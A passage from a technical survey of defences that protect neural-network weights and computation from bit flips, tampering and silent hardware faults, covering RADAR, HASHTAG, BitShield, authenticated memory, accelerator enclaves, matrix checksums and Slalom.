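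|---|---|---|---|
| Linear checksum | Detects nearly all | Can miss it | Can miss it |
| Cryptographic hash | Detects | Detects | Misses it, unless the reference value is signed |
| Authentication code | Detects | Detects | Detects, while the key stays secret |

### RADAR: sums with secret signs

The bit-flip attack by Rakin and colleagues ruins an image classifier with a few well-chosen flips. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, ran it repeatedly on a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights and found that 913 of 1,000 flips hit a weight's top bit. They designed a very small check that looks mainly for such flips:

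1. The system divides each layer's weights into groups, taking weights that are far apart in memory.
2. It adds up the weights in each group to get a sum *M*. A secret key decides which weights to negate first.
3. It keeps two bits, which record whether ⌊*M*/256⌋ and ⌊*M*/128⌋ are odd or even (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down).
4. It stores the correct bits in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't reach.
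5. Whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory to run the model, it computes the two bits again. If they differ from the stored ones, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

If a group has the weights 5, −3, 12 and 7 and no secret signs are used, the sum is 21 and both quotients are 0, which is even. If an attacker flips the top bit of 5, the sum becomes −107 and both quotients become −1, which is odd, so the check detects the change. If the attacker also flips the top bit of −3, the sum returns to 21 and the check misses both flips.

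Now suppose the key negates the second weight. The correct sum is 5 + 3 + 12 + 7 = 27, and both quotients are again 0. After the two flips, the sum is −123 − 125 + 12 + 7 = −229. The quotient for 128 is −2, which is still even, but the quotient for 256 is −1, which is odd, so the check detects the change.

The secret signs make cancellation unpredictable but don't prevent it. With random signs, two top-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time, regardless of direction. Spreading each group's weights across memory helps more, because the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

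With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 9.6 of every 10 flips in ResNet-18, and the reference bits took up 5.6 KB. Ten flips cut the model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and setting the affected groups to zero brought it back to 60.7%. With groups of 128, accuracy recovered to 66.3%, but the reference bits needed more storage. The paper's abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, which its results table doesn't support. Zeroing works because most trained weights are close to zero, and it lets the model keep running until someone reloads a clean copy.

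On a simulated processor with eight small Arm cores, RADAR added 1.8% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3% to that of the smaller ResNet-20, while a 13-bit CRC on the same groups of weights added about 10% to that of ResNet-18.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how RADAR works but not the key or the grouping. This attacker makes ten extra flips to cancel the effect of the first ten on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when each group contained neighbouring weights, but stayed close to its usual level when the weights in each group were spread out. An attacker could also flip the second-highest bits of weights instead of the highest, which the two stored bits often fail to detect. On ResNet-20, this attack needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 flips of the highest bits. Storing a third bit for each group detects these flips.

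### HASHTAG: a stricter check on fewer layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check only the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. They estimate how much the model's error would change if a weight *p* switched sign, using the score

(*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)²,

where *L* is the model's loss, a measure of its error. Each layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, and HASHTAG protects the layers that score highest.

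It feeds the weights of a protected layer, one byte at a time and in a secret order, into the hash

*h*ᵢ = *T*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the next weight and *T* is a shuffled table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Different inputs to *T* always give different outputs. If one weight changes, every later value of *h* therefore differs from the correct one, and the check always detects the change. If several weights change, the last one can bring *h* back to its correct value, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. The check therefore misses such changes about once in 256 times.

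The reference hash and the table take up 257 bytes per layer and are preferably stored in on-chip memory. The system recomputes the hashes every time the model runs. If a hash doesn't match its reference, the system raises an alarm, and the user reloads the weights.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers 50 times each. Protecting one to five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. On an embedded board, the check added less than 1% to the running time. For ResNet-18, the check took 0.7 milliseconds and the model itself took 198.5.

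These results give little evidence of how well HASHTAG would detect an attacker who tries to avoid the check. An attack counts as detected if any of its bit flips changes the hash of a protected layer, and the attacks averaged between 3 and 90 flips depending on the model. The researchers assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG protects, but they tested only the standard attack, which doesn't use this knowledge. In MobileNetV2, HASHTAG protected 5 of 53 layers, so an attacker who flipped bits only in the other 48 would never change a hash. Such an attack might need more flips, but nobody has measured how many. Hashing every layer would detect these flips too, but the computation required grows with the number of weights.

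### BitShield: checking the program as well

A check on the weights can't detect a change to the program that uses them. Some developers compile a model into a standalone program, with the weights and the machine code for each layer in one file. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every bit of the code in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits could each reduce the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing when flipped alone. Low-precision weights gave little protection because the damage was in the code. A weight check inside the program is also code, so a single flip can make the program skip it.

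BitShield protects compiled models with two checks. In the first, the program computes a checksum of its own code before every layer, compares it with a stored value and deliberately crashes if they differ.

The second check is based on how the model reached its answer. For each input, the program measures the distance between the model's output and an equal probability for every class. It then computes the gradient of this distance, which measures how strongly the distance depends on each weight in the last layer, and adds up the gradient's absolute values. The developer records the range of this total on the training data and moves each end of the range outward by 30% of the gap between that end and the average. A total outside the widened range suggests that something has damaged the weights or the code.

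BitShield ties the second check to the code's checksum to make the check hard to disable. The compiler XORs some of the numbers used in the check with the correct checksum, and the running program reverses this by XORing them with the checksum it has just computed. For example, if the number is 1101 and the correct checksum is 0110, the program contains 1011. With intact code, 1011 ⊕ 0110 gives 1101 again. If a bit flip in the code changes the checksum to 0111, the result is 1100, and the wrong number is likely to push the total out of range.

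Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against attackers who knew its design and tried to avoid it. BitShield reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.75% to 2.49%. It stopped every attack on the code, but 7.48% of the attacks on the weights succeeded. That rose to about 15% when the attacker avoided up to 90% of the weight bits, starting with those that most affected the check. Chen and colleagues simulated the bit flips, at rates that other researchers had measured on real DDR4 memory. They measured BitShield's overhead on a real processor, where it averaged 2.47%.

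BitShield's perfect result against code attacks is weaker than it looks. In nearly half of the attempts, the attacker found no usable bits to flip, though this was partly because BitShield had ruled out many candidates. The attackers also chose bits that raised no alarm when flipped alone, and didn't look for sets of flips that cancel out in the code's unkeyed checksum.

All the models in these tests were image classifiers. For ResNet50, the overhead rose from 2.7% with 10 classes to 8.2% with 1,000, because the last layer was larger. A language model may choose among 100,000 or more tokens, so the second check could add much more overhead. Nobody has shown that the check's normal range would be narrow enough to be useful for such a model.

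| | RADAR | HASHTAG | BitShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Two bits from a keyed sum of each group of weights | 8-bit hash of one to five layers | Checksum of the code; total from the last layer's gradient |
| How often | Whenever the processor fetches weights | Every run of the model | Every run of the model |
| Where the reference value is | On-chip memory | On-chip memory | Checksum in the program itself |
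| Response to a mismatch | Sets the group to zero | Raises an alarm; user reloads the weights | Crashes the program or raises an alarm |
| Main result | Detected about 96% of flips in ResNet-18 | Detected all 300 attacks | Stopped 97.5% of attacks |
| Added running time | 1.8–5.3%, simulated | Under 1%, measured | 2.5% on average, measured |
| Test against an informed attacker | Yes, without the key or grouping | No | Yes, but without cancelling flips |

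### The cost of scanning a large model

The 140 GB model in the earlier examples is thousands of times as large as these classifiers. An NVIDIA B200 can read its memory at about 8 TB per second, so one scan of the weights takes at least

140 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 17.5 ms.

Like a scan, every decode step reads all 140 GB of weights and takes at least 17.5 ms, unless the model uses only some of its weights for each token. A separate scan after every step would therefore roughly halve the model's speed when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Less frequent scans slow the model very little, but damage can go unnoticed for longer.

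| Time between scans | Share of the GPU's time | Most decode steps before a scan finds a flip |
|---|---|---|
| One decode step | 50% | 1 |
| 1 second | 1.75% | About 56 |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | About 3,400 |
| 1 hour | 0.0005% | About 206,000 |

If the server handles 64 requests at once, 3,400 steps produce about 220,000 tokens. A scan every minute seems reasonable for a chatbot, since the operator could identify the affected answers afterwards. It would be too slow for a system whose outputs cause immediate physical actions.

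These figures hold only if the GPU can compute the check as fast as it reads the weights. That is plausible for a simple sum, but a cryptographic hash may well take longer. The scan also has to run on the GPU, because copying the weights back to the CPU over the encrypted link would take about 14 seconds.

RADAR avoids the second read by checking the weights when the processor fetches them for use. A GPU program could do the same, but its developers would have to add the check to matrix multiplication code carefully tuned for speed. Checking the results of the multiplication may be simpler and can also reveal faulty arithmetic.

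A scan offers little protection against an attacker who has already taken over the GPU, as in the GPUBreach and GPUThor attacks. The attacker could change the scanning program, or read the key from GPU memory and compute a new tag for altered weights.

### Keyed tags in the space for error correction

The memory controller can check data on every read without help from the model's software. Server memory with error correction typically stores 8 extra bytes for every 64 bytes of data. SafeGuard (2022) and CSI:Rowhammer (2023), two research designs for CPU memory, use this space mainly for an authentication code. The controller holds the key, computes the code when it writes a 64-byte line and checks it when it reads the line back. With a 64-bit code, which fills all 8 bytes, a corrupted line passes the check with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, however many bits have flipped.

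The disadvantage is weaker error correction. SECDED normally treats the line as eight separate words, so it can repair up to eight flips if each falls in a different word. A tag can only detect errors, so SafeGuard also reserves the 10 bits needed for a code that can repair one flip in the whole line. This leaves at most 54 bits for the tag.

CSI:Rowhammer instead repairs errors by flipping bits in the damaged line and recomputing the tag until it matches. Correcting a single flip in the data takes at most 512 attempts. Two flips can take about 131,000 and three about 22 million, so the method is practical for ordinary faults but quickly becomes slower as the number of flips grows. Both designs have been evaluated only in simulation.

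The method is less suited to GPUs with GDDR memory, which store only 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. That leaves room for a 16-bit tag, which misses one corrupted block in 65,536. If each of the roughly 57,000 bits that GPUThor flipped on the A6000 had been in a different block with a 16-bit tag, the expected number of missed blocks would have been

57,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.9.

The tags would have detected nearly all the other flips, giving the operator plenty of warning, but repair by trial would be unreliable. A 32-byte block has 256 data bits to try, and each wrong attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the tag. The search would therefore accept a wrong repair for about one in 256 badly damaged blocks.

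A GPU could instead combine the check bits of four blocks into one 64-bit tag for 128 bytes. It would then have to read all four blocks to check any one of them, which would slow down programs that read small, scattered pieces of data. It probably wouldn't slow down reading weights, because the GPU fetches them in long runs.

Tags in the memory controller protect everything in memory, including the page table that GPUThor corrupted to take control of the GPU. A long enough tag would almost certainly have detected that bit flip. But the controller, like ordinary ECC, gives a valid tag to any data that software writes, so it can't stop an attacker who gains write access another way.

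### One version number for all the weights

Authentication tags alone can't detect when someone replaces data and its tag with older copies of both. The counter tree that early SGX used to detect this would take up about 20 GB for a 140 GB model. Chips designed for neural networks can avoid the tree because they write to memory in a predictable order.

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, use the same kind of encryption and authentication as earlier secure processors:

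ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address ‖ version)

tag = H(ciphertext, address ‖ version).

AES and H each use a secret key, and ‖ joins two values. The version must be different every time the chip writes to the same address, and a read must use the version from the latest write. An ordinary processor can't predict what a program will write, so it has to store a version for every line of memory.

In MGX, all the weights share one version number, which the chip keeps in a register and increases only when it loads a new model. Intermediate results change, but each layer normally writes its output once per input, so MGX builds their version from the input number and the layer number. For example, layer 2 uses version (7, 2) for the seventh input and (8, 2) for the eighth. If an intruder puts back the old output while the chip is processing the eighth input, the tag made with (7, 2) doesn't match.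 The chip can work out every version, so it needs no stored counters and no tree.

MGX still has to keep the tags in memory, but it needs fewer of them because the chip moves data in large pieces. One 64-bit tag covers 1 KB, so the tags for 140 GB of weights would take up about 1.1 GB, compared with 17.5 GB if every 64-byte line had its own tag.

In simulation, MGX slowed both inference and training by less than 1%. Protection with a counter tree slowed inference by 15% and training by 24%. The tests covered only four image classifiers, all small by today's standards. The training figures are rough estimates that leave out weight updates, the step in which the weights' version number has to change.

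*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), from the same team, applies this idea to a complete accelerator that doesn't need to trust the host's CPU. The chip has a small set of instructions, none of which can output secret data unencrypted. The host still schedules the work and tells the chip which version to use when it reads intermediate results. A wrong version produces garbage but reveals no secret data. The chip can also sign hashes of the weights, input, output and instruction sequence so that users can check the result.

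A GuardNN prototype on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, but it only encrypts data. The results for integrity checking come from simulation, which also included a vision transformer and the language model BERT. The paper gives an average overhead of 1.05% for inference with both encryption and integrity checking, but this seems to be a misprint for 1.05 times the normal running time, or 5% overhead, because the paper elsewhere reports 5% for one of the same models.

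*TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, is intended for phones, cars and other devices in which a neural processing unit (NPU) shares memory with the CPU. A program in a CPU enclave keeps one version number for each array of weights or intermediate results, or for each part of an array. A conventional counter tree protects the small region of memory that holds these numbers. In simulations, NPUs performed on average 7.5–10.0% better than with a counter tree for all of memory, and 8.7–13.3% better when three NPUs shared the memory. These results don't show how much slower TNPU is than an unprotected chip.

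Language models usually cache intermediate results from earlier tokens, and this cache grows as the answer gets longer. Under MGX's rule, one version number per request would be enough if the chip wrote to each memory location only once. But servers reuse parts of this memory for other requests, so the chip would have to track a version number for each part. That should still take far fewer version numbers than one for every 64-byte line.

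*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 accelerator enclave designs, including MGX, GuardNN and TNPU. Many don't encrypt the accelerator's memory, which leaves them open to physical attacks. According to the survey, accelerator enclaves are not yet widely used, partly because most designs work with only one type of accelerator. This kind of protection has to be built into the chip, so operators can't add it to GPUs they already own.

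## Checksums on matrix arithmetic

A faulty processor can multiply correct weights wrongly, and error-correcting memory and authentication codes protect only stored data. Running every multiplication twice would reveal many faults but double the work. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) instead checks the matrix product, which takes far less work than computing it.

People had already used matrix checksums in desk calculations when Huang and Abraham's *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984) turned them into a systematic method for machines with many small processors.

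### Row and column sums

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product, *C*, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column check has three steps:

1. Add up each column of *A*, which gives (4, 6).
2. Multiply this by *B*, which gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).
3. Add up each column of *C*, which gives (19 + 43, 22 + 50) = (62, 72).

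The results match because adding up the columns of a matrix is the same as multiplying it on the left by a row of ones, *e*, and the grouping of the factors doesn't matter:

(*eA*)*B* = *e*(*AB*).

The row check instead uses the row sums of *B*, which are 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by the column vector of these sums gives 41 and 93, which match the row sums of *C*.

| Change to *C* | Column sums (correct: 62, 72) | Row sums (correct: 41, 93) | Result |
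|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62, 72 | 41, 93 | Both checks pass |
| 50 becomes 58 | 62, 80 | 41, 101 | Column 2 and row 2 fail |
| 19 becomes 20, 43 becomes 42 | 62, 72 | 42, 92 | Column check passes; both rows fail |
| As above, and 22 becomes 21, 50 becomes 51 | 62, 72 | 41, 93 | Both checks pass |

A single wrong entry lies where the failing row and column cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so subtracting 8 from that entry restores it to 50. In the third case, the changes of +1 and −1 cancel within a column, so only the row check detects them. Neither check detects the fourth case. Huang and Abraham call this kind of pattern a loop and prove that it requires at least four wrong entries.

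Newer versions can locate an error from one side alone. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a second sum, with each entry multiplied by its position. In the second row of *C*, (43, 58), the plain sum is 8 too high and the weighted sum, 1 × 43 + 2 × 58 = 159, is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8 gives the error's position, 2. This works only if the row has a single error.

For *n* × *n* matrices, the sums take on the order of *n*² operations and the multiplication *n*³, so the sums make up a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow. Errors also become less likely to cancel by chance. Huang and Abraham calculate that if a faulty processor fills the result with random errors, the checks detect them at least 98.4% of the time when *n* is 5 and 99.99995% when *n* is 20. An attacker would choose the errors instead, and could use the fourth row of the table.

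### A secret random vector

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a check that also works against chosen errors. It replaces the ones with a column of random numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

With *r* = (2, 5), *Br* is (40, 54) and *A*(*Br*) is (148, 336). The altered product in the table's last row has rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), so *Cr* is (145, 339) and the check fails. The four changes would cancel only if the two numbers in *r* were equal.

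The same reasoning gives a general error bound. Let *D* = *C* − *AB* be the error. If *C* is wrong, some row of *D* has a nonzero entry *d*ⱼ, and the check can pass only if

*d*₁*r*₁ + … + *d*ₙ*r*ₙ = 0

for that row. Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of *r*ⱼ satisfies this equation. If the verifier picks each number from *N* equally likely values, a wrong product therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/*N*. Repeating the check *k* times with independent vectors reduces this to 1/*N*ᵏ.

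The check takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3*n*² multiplications of numbers. For *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million, compared with 69 billion to compute the product the ordinary way.

This check suits an untrusted GPU, provided *r* stays secret. The GPU does the compute-intensive multiplication and could return any result, so a slower trusted processor checks it. But an attacker who knows that *r* is (2, 5) can add 5 to the first entry of a row of *C* and subtract 2 from the second. This changes *Cr* by 5 × 2 − 2 × 5 = 0, so the check still passes.

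The verifier also has to prevent changes after the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a safe order in which the system freezes the claimed product, then draws the secret vector, runs the test inside protected hardware and uses only the frozen copy. The check was off in every configuration the paper evaluated.

### Slalom's checks in the enclave

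Slalom, the system that hides activations with random masks, can also skip the masks and use only Freivalds' check. The enclave then checks each matrix product that the GPU returns and computes the nonlinear steps itself. Those steps are only about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16.

Freivalds' check saves nothing if the GPU multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when a language model generates one token for one user. *Maverick* (2026) points out that checking such a product takes on the order of *n*² operations, as much as computing it. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, avoid this cost by using the fact that the weights *W* don't change. The enclave picks a secret vector *s*, computes *Ws* once and stores both. When the GPU claims that *y* = *xW*, the enclave tests whether

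*y* · *s* = *x* · (*Ws*).

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each test takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The enclave can reuse *s* for every layer and input because *s* never leaves it. After *m* checks, the chance that any wrong result has passed is at most *m* times the chance for one check. Soter also prepared its tests in advance, but it had to send the test inputs to the GPU, where Saini and colleagues learned to recognise them.

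The error bound requires exact arithmetic, so Slalom converts inputs and weights to whole numbers and calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points in the three models reported. Slalom picks the entries of *s* from about a million values and checks every layer twice, so a wrong result for a layer passes both checks with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰. For a 50-layer network, the server has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

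Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA TITAN XP. Compared with running the whole model in the enclave, Slalom processed up to 20.3 times as many images per second for VGG16, 3.6 times for the standard MobileNet and 6.6 to 14.4 times for ResNets. Masking the inputs as well reduced the gain for VGG16 to 10.7 times.

Checked inference was still roughly 16 times slower than unchecked inference on a GPU. The enclave alone processed 16 MobileNet images per second and the GPU alone processed 900, so a 3.6-fold improvement over the enclave gives about 58. MobileNet was chosen as a hard case because it does little arithmetic per layer, so using the GPU saves less. The GPU's work took at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

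### Checks on attention

Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones, is harder to check. It multiplies intermediate results by each other, so the enclave has no fixed matrix for which to precompute *Ws*. The table of comparison scores also grows with the square of the prompt's length. Under Slalom's division of labour, the GPU has to send these scores to the enclave, which computes the softmax (the function that turns scores into proportions) and sends the results back.

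Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, tested this division on an Intel TDX machine with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their system, VeriAttn, also moves the softmax to the GPU and has the enclave verify it. Compared with the older division, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster for 6,000-token prompts, and each token 3.86 to 5.42 times faster for 10,000-token answers.

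For those long answers, VeriAttn was only 2.21 to 3.15 times faster than running everything in the enclave. The older way of dividing the work was therefore slower than not using the GPU at all, because moving data back and forth took more time than the GPU saved. VeriAttn makes the GPU worth using again, but it doesn't hide the model or the prompts from the GPU.

A GPU can also run Freivalds' check on its own work to detect accidental faults. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measures the time taken by ten repetitions of the check in 32-bit arithmetic on three types of hardware. When run as separate matrix-vector products, the ten repetitions took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication itself for small matrices, and 3–12% as long for matrices with *n* of at least 16,384. Based on the operation count alone, they should take 30/*n* as long, or about 0.2% for *n* = 16,384. They take longer because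 a GPU uses little of its computing power when it processes one vector at a time. Combining the ten vectors into one small matrix made the check six to seven times faster on an H100.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

Models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of additions. In bfloat16, consecutive numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. The two sides of a checksum add numbers in different orders, so they usually differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. The check has to accept differences below some threshold, so it misses smaller faults.

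The classical threshold is *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each entry's sum and *u* is the format's relative rounding error. The theory holds only when *Ku* is at most 0.01. With *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, so the theory gives no usable threshold for bfloat16, which many models use.

V-ABFT, a method by Gao and colleagues, sets the threshold for flagging an error by estimating the likely rounding difference from the maximum, minimum and mean of each row. In bfloat16, its thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error. An earlier statistical method's thresholds were 160 to 4,200 times the actual error across the formats tested. V-ABFT raised no false alarms and detected every bit flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 matrices. It slowed multiplication by 12% on average on Ascend accelerators.

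They also found that a check can use a threshold about 1,000 times smaller if it runs before the result is rounded. Accelerators usually add up low-precision products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the final result, so developers have to build this earlier check into the multiplication program.

### A threshold measured for bfloat16

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the rounding differences directly. He multiplied random 4,096 × 4,096 bfloat16 matrices in 20,000 fault-free runs on an NVIDIA T4 and compared the row sums, which gave about 80 million differences. He divided each difference by a scale computed from the absolute values in *A* and *B*.

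He wanted at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 row checks, so each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 4 billion times. That rate is too low to measure with 80 million rows, so he fitted a curve to the largest differences and extrapolated to a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. A second fit to only the most extreme 0.1% gave a threshold 6% higher. The extrapolation assumes that rows behave independently even at the extremes.

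He then flipped random bits in finished products. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which the check detected an error.

| Bits flipped | 1 flip | 2 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

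Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90% of exponent flips. The check detected 304 of 400 single flips, or 76%.

His figures also show why the check misses so many bit flips. The scale for each row is about 4.2 million, so the threshold corresponds to a change of about 13 in the row sum. A typical entry in the product has a size of about 21. Flipping a sign changes an entry by twice its size, which exceeds 13 for about three quarters of entries, close to the 78% of sign flips detected. Flipping one of the lowest fraction bits changes an entry by at most about 3%, or less than 1 for a typical entry. Many of the missed exponent flips probably shrank an entry towards zero, which changes the row sum by no more than the entry's size.

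Khosla detected between 73% and 81% of sign flips as *K* increased from 512 to 8,192, although he had expected detection to get worse. The results cover only one GPU model and one kind of random matrix, so operators would have to measure the threshold again on their own hardware. He also checked the products after their final rounding. An earlier check could probably detect smaller errors in the multiplication itself, but it would miss a flip that happens afterward.

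The GPUHammer experiments showed that a single flip in the lowest fraction bits rarely matters, but defective chips may produce many small errors. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tested checksums in 2025 on 15 faulty production machines, using 32-bit arithmetic to avoid the bfloat16 problem. The check missed the silent corruption on 14 of them, which Ma and colleagues attribute to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. This is the most worrying result for ABFT because the faults were real, while the higher detection rates come from artificial flips.

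### One checksum for the whole attention step

Ordinary ABFT checks each matrix multiplication separately, so the softmax between the two multiplications in attention goes unchecked. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes Flash-ABFT, a single check that covers both multiplications and the softmax.

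For each token, attention computes a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that come from the softmax. Suppose the value vectors are (2, 6) and (4, 8), with weights of 1 and 3 before division by their total. The output is

[1 × (2, 6) + 3 × (4, 8)] ÷ 4 = (3.5, 7.5),

which sums to 11. Flash-ABFT adds up each value vector first, giving 8 and 12, and computes their weighted average: (1 × 8 + 3 × 12) ÷ 4 = 11. The hardware can treat the sum as one extra entry in each value vector and process it along with the rest.

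In two simulated chip designs, the checking circuits needed at most 5.3% more chip area and less than 1.9% more energy, not counting memory. On average, they needed 4.55% more area and 1.53% more power. Titopoulos and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with one random bit flip each, using the first attention layer of four language models. Depending on the model, the check detected 96.9–98.9% of the flips and missed 0.3–0.5%. In another 0.6–2.7% of runs, it raised a false alarm because the flip had hit the checking circuits.

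Some of the missed flips produced invalid numbers, such as "not a number". Khosla found a similar bug in his own analysis, where the comparison with the threshold counted invalid numbers as correct. The bug had lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. Testing for invalid numbers separately avoids the problem.

However, the claim that one check covers all of attention seems too strong. In the published formulas, the output and its checksum use the same weights. If a fault changes the weight 3 in the example to 5, the output becomes (22, 46) ÷ 6, which sums to 68/6. The checksum becomes (8 + 60) ÷ 6, also 68/6, so the check passes. An error in the comparison scores or in the division total should also go undetected. The simulated flips also hit the registers that hold these values, which makes the high detection rates hard to explain. Until someone resolves this, designers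 should probably add a separate check for the multiplication that produces the scores.

### Choosing which layers to check

Not every fault affects the answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 kinds of task, flipping one random bit per run in either a weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and up to about 5 on mathematics and coding.

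The damage depended on where and when the fault occurred:

- Faults in intermediate results did the most harm to multiple-choice answers while the model was producing its first output token, since that token usually contains the answer.
- The last three or four blocks were more fragile than earlier ones, because little computation remained to dilute the error.
- A layer that shrinks its data to fewer numbers concentrates an error, and one that expands the data spreads it out.
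- Flipping the top exponent bit did far more damage than any other flip. For Phi on a yes-or-no task, it reduced accuracy to about 63%, compared with at least 80% for other bits.

Huang and colleagues therefore suggest putting checksums only on the layers that shrink their data or keep it the same size. These layers account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic in the three models. Protecting them prevented 80.0% to 90.3% of the accuracy loss from the faults, depending on the model and task.

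This measures avoided accuracy loss, not the share of faults detected. The study gives no running time for the partial checks. It uses the 31% to estimate their overhead relative to checking every layer, but fetching the data for a checksum often takes longer than calculating it. The time saved could therefore be larger or smaller than this estimate.

### When the weights are already wrong

ABFT compares two ways of computing the same result, so it can't detect corrupted weights that both use. Suppose the 8 in *B* becomes 9 before ABFT computes any checksums. The product then has the rows (19, 24) and (43, 54). Two of its four entries are wrong, but the checksums still match.

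Multiplying the column sums of *A* by the corrupted *B* gives (62, 78), which matches the column sums of the wrong product. The row sums of the corrupted *B* are 11 and 16, and multiplying *A* by these gives 43 and 97, which match the wrong product's row sums. Both checks pass because the processor multiplied *A* by the corrupted *B* correctly.

The selective checks from Huang and colleagues miss faults in the stored weights because their formula multiplies the checksum of the inputs by the weights currently in memory. Titopoulos and colleagues assume that another mechanism protects the data in memory. Khosla corrupted only the finished matrix product, so his detection rates don't cover faults in the weights.

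The remedy is to compute the row sums of *B* while the weights are known to be correct and store them somewhere safe. With the original sums, 11 and 15, the rows of the product should add up to 41 and 93, but they add up to 43 and 97. Storing one sum per row adds less than 0.1% to the memory needed for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The check covers both the arithmetic and the weights without a separate scan of memory, although it still misses changes smaller than the rounding tolerance.

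Slalom checks the GPU's matrix arithmetic with secret multipliers, *s*. The enclave computes and saves *Ws* from the genuine weights, *W*, so a GPU that uses altered weights almost always fails the check. But if someone alters the weight file before the enclave reads it, the enclave will compute *Ws* from the altered weights and the check won't detect the change. The owner therefore still needs a signed hash or authentication code on the file.

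### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Most of the evidence for ABFT concerns accidents.

| Source | Evidence for the check | Does it hold against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Abraham | Proofs for a few wrong entries; calculation for random errors | No, chosen errors can cancel |
| Gao and colleagues | Artificial bit flips | Not tested |
| Khosla | Random flips in finished products | Not tested |
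| Titopoulos and colleagues | One random flip per simulated run | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | One random flip per run | Not tested |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Proof for a malicious server | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| Chen and colleagues | Design for a malicious GPU; measured speed | Intended to, but floating-point rounding leaves room for small changes |

The rounding tolerance matters more against an attacker than against accidental faults. Slalom uses exact arithmetic, so even the smallest change has almost no chance of passing the check. With floating-point arithmetic, an attacker who keeps every change below the threshold can pass each time, even without knowing *r*. None of these studies tested whether such small changes could steer a language model towards a chosen answer.

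Someone who controls the GPU can defeat a check that runs on it, as with scans of stored weights. Slalom and VeriAttn therefore run their checks in an enclave. These checks depend on keeping *s* secret, because an attacker who read it from the enclave's memory could alter results without being detected.

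## Repeated computation and replay

Some processors occasionally give wrong answers without reporting an error. Checksums on matrix arithmetic can detect these errors with little extra computation, but rounding can hide the smaller ones. Repeating a calculation and comparing the results exactly can reveal errors of any size, if correct runs produce identical bits.

### Faulty chips in large fleets

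Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported finding a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores have small manufacturing defects and sometimes compute wrongly.

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, found hundreds of faulty CPUs among hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines. One core gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. A program that used this power function to calculate file sizes got zero for some files and skipped them, so they went missing from a database. The machine's logs recorded no errors, and engineers had to narrow the search from a whole cluster to one machine and then to one core.

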